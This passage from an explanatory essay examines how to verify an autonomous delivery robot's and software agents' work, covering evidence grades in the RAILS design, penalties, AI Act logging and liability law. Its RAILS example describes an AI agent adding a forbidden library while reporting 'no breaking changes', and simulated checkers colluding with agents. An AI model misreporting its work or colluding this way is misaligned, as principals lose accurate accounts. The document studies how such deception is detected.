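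Other measures protect the parts themselves. Trans.INFO describes a motion sensor that belongs to one recording unit, new encryption keys, and seals whose serial numbers are stored in the device's memory. An inspector can presumably detect a replaced seal by comparing its number with the stored one.

These measures make fraud harder, but both sensors are still on the company's lorry, where somebody can block the satellite signal. Blocking it creates a gap much like the one a tunnel causes, and for that stretch the inspector again has only the gearbox signal. A map showing no tunnel there would be grounds for suspicion but not proof of a false speed. Perhaps for this reason, the system does not rely on the sealed box alone. Its legal definition on EUR-Lex, the EU's online database of law, also includes a "remote early detection facility", which officials use for targeted roadside checks.

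### Which of the robot's duties hardware can establish

The pharmacy could add a second signal, like the tachograph's, by sealing its own temperature logger inside the parcel. The logger would stay next to the medicine even if somebody moved the robot's sensor, and the operator could not replace it without breaking the seal. Each of the robot's duties needs an outside source like this, though for different parts of the evidence.

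| Duty | What secure hardware in the robot can establish | What needs an outside observer |
|---|---|---|
| Deliver to locker 4 by 14:00 | The expected program ran and commanded the arm to release the parcel | Whether P-308 is in the locker, and since when |
| Keep the parcel below 8 °C | The expected routine read the sensor at the recorded intervals, and nobody changed the values | Whether the sensor was beside the medicine and measured correctly |
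| Notify within five minutes | A trusted routine tried to send the notice at 14:00, despite any malware | Whether the notice arrived, and why it did not |

Secure hardware helps most in proving that the machine met its duty to notify, because the chip sends the message itself, and least in proving the delivery. It can prove that the program commanded the arm, which is the first of the five meanings of "done", but the locker's own sensor is much better evidence of the delivery.

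An outside observer can be useful without seeing the parcel. *WaveVerif* (2025) uses the sounds a robot makes to check its movements, because measures that protect the controller and its communications often cannot detect what the robot physically does. A microphone near the lockers could show that the arm moved at 13:52, even if the operator had altered the chip, but not whether the gripper was holding anything.

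## Who should bear the loss when the evidence is missing?

Even with a locker sensor, a sealed logger and a separate mailbox, some of the robot's duties will end as "undetermined", and the pharmacy must still decide whether to pay. Suppose the pharmacy owes €10 for each refrigerated delivery, and cooling the box costs the operator €4 per trip. A parcel arrives on time, but the pharmacy receives no temperature readings for the trip.

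### Three rules and two robots

The readings could be missing because the cooling ran but a network outage lost them, or because the operator left the cooling off to save €4 and deleted them.

| Who bears the loss | The cooling ran, and an outage lost the readings | The cooling was off, and the operator deleted the readings |
|---|---|---|
| The creditor | The pharmacy pays €10 for proper work | The pharmacy pays €10, and the operator keeps the €4 it saved |
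| The executor's operator | The operator loses €10 it had earned | The operator loses €10, which is more than it saved |
| Whoever could have kept the record most cheaply | The operator loses €10, because a memory chip in the robot would have preserved the readings | The operator loses €10 for the same reason |

Under each rule, the same party must pay in both columns, because the pharmacy has the same evidence in both cases. Choosing a rule therefore means choosing which mistake to accept. The loss can also be much larger than the fee, since the pharmacy may have to throw the medicine away.

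The third rule has the advantage of charging the party who can prevent the next gap. Economists who study accidents recommend a similar test for deciding who should pay for them. The third rule gives the same result as the second for the cold duty, but it may not for other duties. If the pharmacy chose the lockers and declined a model that stores its entries during an outage, it should bear the loss when a locker entry is missing.

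The rule is hard to apply after a dispute has begun. The operator could argue that a sealed logger in the parcel would have been cheaper than any record the pharmacy would trust from the robot. That argument could easily cost more than €10, so the contract should state who keeps which record for each duty. It should also allow time for late records. If the robot stores its readings and sends them an hour later, the pharmacy need only delay payment until they arrive.

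### How large a penalty has to be

Suppose the pharmacy pays by default but hides a sealed logger in one parcel in twenty, and the operator cannot tell which. An operator that leaves the cooling off gains g = €4. It has a chance p = 5% of paying a penalty F, so it can expect to gain

g − pF

If the operator cares only about money, it will run the cooling only if this is negative:

pF > g, or F > g / p = €4 / 0.05 = €80

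The €80 includes any refund of the fee. A penalty eight times the fee may be hard to enforce in court or to collect from a small company. Putting loggers in half the parcels would reduce the minimum to €8, so the pharmacy could deter the operator just by withholding the €10 fee.

Withholding the fee whenever readings are missing has a similar effect. An operator that sends no readings then loses €10 on every trip to save €4. This works only if the operator cannot send false readings instead. If it can, the pharmacy again depends on its hidden loggers.

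### What changes when honest operators pay too

The loggers might report by radio, and the contract might treat a silent logger as a breach. An outage would then cost an honest operator the penalty. Let q be the chance of a penalty after a properly cooled trip. Cooling now costs the operator qF in expected penalties, so the condition becomes

(p − q)F > g

| Outages on trips with a logger | q | Penalty must exceed | Cost to an honest operator per trip, at that penalty |
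|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | €80 | €0 |
| 20% | 1% | €100 | €1 |
| 50% | 2.5% | €160 | €4 |
| 80% | 4% | €400 | €16 |
| All | 5% | No penalty is enough | n/a |

If outages occur on half the trips, an honest operator pays as much in expected penalties as for cooling, so it will raise its price or stop working for the pharmacy.

Excusing operators when their loggers are silent would require the same minimum penalty. If outages affect 20% of trips, the chance of catching an uncooled parcel falls from 5% to 4%, so the minimum is again €4 / 0.04 = €100. But honest operators would pay nothing. So if operators cannot cause outages, penalising silence costs honest ones money without adding any deterrence.

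If an operator can jam the loggers, excusing missing records reduces p, the chance of detection, to zero, and no penalty will deter the operator. The pharmacy should therefore excuse an outage only when a third party, such as the network company, confirms it.

### Payment according to the grade of evidence

In *RAILS* (June 2026), de Valois-Franklin and Bogdan of Evolutionairy AI describe a design that makes payment to software agents depend on the quality of the evidence. A neutral service would decide whether an agent met its obligation, then instruct a payment system to release, refund or hold the money.

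The parties first sign an *obligation object*, which identifies them and the agents that may act for them. It sets out the task, the acceptance criteria, the evidence each side must supply, and the rules for choosing checkers, making payments and finalizing decisions. Its hash ties all later records to this text.

Each piece of evidence then receives one of six grades. The robot examples are an adaptation.

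| Grade | Evidence | Example from the robot's delivery |
|---|---|---|
| SELF | The agent's unsigned report | "Delivered" |
| SIGN | A report signed by the agent | The robot's signed receipt |
| WIT | A statement signed by an outside witness | A porter confirms seeing the parcel go in |
| REC | A signed receipt from an outside system with no interest in the result | The locker company's receipt |
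| ATT | An attestation from protected hardware | The robot's chip proves which routine ran |
| PROOF | A cryptographic proof that a computation was correct | Proof that software applied the agreed temperature rule to the readings |

Each grade outranks those above it in the table, except that neither WIT nor REC outranks the other. The obligation object sets a minimum grade, called a floor. Every checker must declare which evidence it relied on, and its verdict takes the grade of the weakest item. If that grade is below the floor, the verdict doesn't count.

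This produces an odd result for WIT and REC, where good supporting evidence can disqualify a verdict. A checker that relies only on the locker's receipt has grade REC. If it also relies on the porter's statement, its grade drops to SIGN, the highest grade that both items reach, and a floor of REC would exclude it.

The ranking also suits software better than parcels. A minimum rank of ATT would reject the locker's receipt, even though it is better evidence of delivery, and accept proof that the robot's program commanded the arm. To require the locker's receipt, the pharmacy would have to name it in the list of required evidence.

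### "No breaking changes"

The main example in *RAILS* is an invented software job. A company offers an agent $1,500 to fix a fault that charges customers twice, and the agent's side posts a $500 deposit. The obligation forbids new outside software libraries without approval, and it sets separate floors for three decisions:

- releasing the fee requires ATT;
- holding the deposit requires WIT;
- final settlement requires ATT.

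A hold is easier to undo than a payment, which presumably explains its lower floor.

The agent fixes the fault but adds a forbidden library, and the tests pass. Its report reads "Issue resolved, no breaking changes." The record of changed files, signed by protected hardware, shows that the agent added the library.

Six checkers examine the work. One, a program that compares the file record with the list of prohibitions, returns FAIL, and the other five return PASS. One of those five, a language model, accepted the agent's report and declared it as part of its evidence, so its grade is SELF and its vote doesn't count. The service decides that the agent completed the task but broke a rule. It releases $1,300, withholds $200 for removing the library, and holds the deposit for a 24-hour appeal period. The decision becomes final if the evidence meets the floor, the checkers' combined confidence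 is high enough, all conflicts are resolved, and the appeal period is over.

The floor removed a misleading vote, but the program that checked the prohibitions found the library. Without that program, every remaining checker would have passed the work, including a human reviewer who had read the file changes. Votes are normally combined by weighted majority, and with equal weights one FAIL would lose to four PASSes. The result in the example therefore also needs a rule that one proven breach of a prohibition is enough to fail the work.

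In RAILS, an obligation expires and counts as a default if nobody submits evidence by the deadline. If the evidence is too weak and neither a human arbiter nor an appeal settles the matter, the obligation closes as "unverifiable" and the service issues no payment instruction. This prevents the agent's side from collecting the fee, but a refund also requires an instruction, so the money could stay with whoever holds it. The contract would still have to say who gets it. An agent without good evidence might also do better to submit an unsupported self-report than to submit nothing, which counts as a default.

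### What the tests of RAILS covered

De Valois-Franklin and Bogdan had nine language models judge 180 artificial reports of completed work. When the only evidence was the agent's unsupported word, the share of defective work approved ranged from 0% to 96.7% across the models. The four models that approved none of it approved only 41.7% to 50% of the legitimate work. In matched pairs of a true and a false report with the same wording, no model approved the true one more often. The strict models were therefore refusing more reports of both kinds without detecting which were false.

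With the floor in place, no defective work got through, whichever model served as judge, because the design rejects every bare self-report, including honest ones. In a separate simulation of jobs worth between $1 and $100,000, no jobs cleared under a fixed floor of ATT. Lower floors for small jobs raised the share that cleared to 40.7%, while 99.9% of the money still required ATT or better.

The floor also held in about 1.23 million simulated attacks, which shows that the program follows its rule. That rule relies on checkers declaring their evidence honestly. When simulated checkers colluded with agents and lied about their evidence, audits took a median of about 547 rounds to catch them at a 2% audit rate and about 46 at a 40% rate.

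None of these tests used real payments. The rules for setting and seizing deposits are still proposals, and nobody has shown that the deposits would cover the losses.

### The AI Act's logging duty

The law will require some machines to keep logs. Article 12 of the EU AI Act, as reproduced in the European Commission's *Article 12*, requires high-risk AI systems to allow the automatic recording of events throughout their lifetime. The logs must help people identify risks and monitor the system in use. The article sets minimum log contents only for certain biometric systems, and Zhao points out that it doesn't specify which records would settle a particular claim. A log could comply with the article without showing, for example, whether a parcel arrived.

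The duty does not apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July, postponed the duty to 2 December 2027 for the sensitive uses listed in Annex III and to 2 August 2028 for AI in the regulated products covered by Annex I.

The amendment also moved machinery, which probably includes a delivery robot, out of the group of products that must meet the Act's high-risk requirements directly. The Commission must instead add matching requirements to the EU's Machinery Regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), and these must apply by 2 August 2028. According to EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230*, harmonised standards for AI under that regulation are not yet available. So it is still unclear what a robot's log will have to contain.

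The new requirements will cover only high-risk AI, such as certain safety components. The amended definition of a safety component covers those meant to prevent or reduce risks to people's health and safety or to property, and those whose failure endangers them. The robot's obstacle detection would probably qualify. The program that marks orders as delivered probably would not, because the amendment's preamble excludes from the safety functions any AI meant only for automation, efficiency or convenience. The cooling control is harder to classify because its failure could spoil a medicine.

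### When a manufacturer withholds the record

European product liability law attaches a consequence to missing evidence. *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) counts software as a product and applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to implement it in national law. Robots placed on the market earlier remain under the 1985 directive.

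Suppose a patient falls ill after taking medicine that got warm in a new robot, and sues the robot's manufacturer. Under the directive:

1. The patient presents enough facts and evidence to make the claim plausible.
2. At the patient's request, the court orders the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence at its disposal, as far as this is necessary and proportionate. The court can protect trade secrets.
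3. If the manufacturer does not disclose the evidence, the court presumes that the robot was defective.
4. The manufacturer may try to rebut the presumption.

The patient must still prove the illness and its connection with the defect. The court presumes the connection if the robot was defective and the harm is typical of that defect. If technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove the defect, the connection or both, the court must presume whichever of them the patient shows to be likely.

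This comes close to the rule that the party with the record bears the loss, but it leaves gaps. A temperature log that the robot never made is not obviously "at the defendant's disposal", and the directive does not specify what happens if the manufacturer deleted a log before the lawsuit. The log may also belong to the robot's operator, which is liable as a manufacturer only in some cases, such as when it built the robot for its own use.

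The directive gives the pharmacy little help with its €10. It allows only natural persons to claim for their own losses, and only for injury, damaged property or lost data. It largely excludes property and data used for professional purposes. The contract still governs disputes about a late parcel or a missing reading.

### What courts infer from destroyed evidence

Courts have long held missing evidence against the party that should have produced it. In *Armory v Delamirie*, an English case of 1722, a chimney sweep's boy took a jewel he had found to a goldsmith, whose apprentice removed the stones. The goldsmith did not produce them, so the judge told the jury to assume they were of the finest quality.

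Modern rules can be narrower. Rule 37(e) of the US Federal Rules of Civil Procedure covers electronic records that a party should have preserved for an expected or ongoing lawsuit. It applies if the party lost the records by failing to take reasonable steps to keep them and they cannot be restored or replaced. If the loss harms the other side's case, the court may order measures to repair that harm. The court may presume that the records were unfavourable only if the party intended to deprive its opponent of them.

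The rule applies to a robot's logs as it does to emails. An operator risks the presumption if it deletes readings after a complaint in order to hide them, but probably not if its system routinely deletes them after a week, before anyone complains. The rule also doesn't require anyone to create a record. The pharmacy should therefore put a retention period in the contract and complain in writing as soon as it notices a gap, so that the operator has reason to expect a lawsuit.

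### Cost, privacy and thinner records

Better evidence can cost more than the loss it prevents. If a sealed logger costs €1 per trip, putting one in every parcel adds 10% to a €10 delivery fee. If 2% of trips end as "undetermined" and the pharmacy pays for them anyway, it risks an average of 20 cents in fees per trip. For inexpensive medicines, paying may be the better choice. De Valois-Franklin and Bogdan similarly accept that a $5 job doesn't justify six checkers and protected hardware.

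Paying by default encourages more missing reports, so a monthly limit on them is useful here too. At a 2% outage rate, about ten of 500 monthly trips would have no record. If twenty records are missing, the pharmacy has good reason to investigate, although a single long outage could also be the cause.

Detailed records can also reveal who received which medicine, and when. Article 19 of the AI Act, as published on artificialintelligenceact.eu, will require providers of high-risk systems to keep logs under their control for at least six months, unless other law, particularly data protection law, provides otherwise. The pharmacy can avoid a conflict with the operator's 30-day deletion duty by giving the robot only a parcel number.

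The most difficult objection is that operators will record less if the pharmacy uses their records against them. Suppose an operator loses its €10 fee when its log shows a warm box, but loses nothing when the log is missing. After a cooling failure, it saves €10 by deleting the log. The contract can reverse this incentive by charging €10 for a failure the operator reports, €15 for a missing record, and far more for a false one. But an honest operator that loses its readings in an outage would then pay more than one that admits a failure, which is another reason to accept outside proof of an outage.

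This works only for records that the contract lists. Engineers also keep diagnostic logs that no customer has asked for, because they need them to find out why the cooling failed. An operator that expects these logs to be used in every fee dispute may stop keeping them. The pharmacy could promise not to use them in such disputes, but that promise would not bind an injured patient, who could still ask a court to order the logs disclosed.
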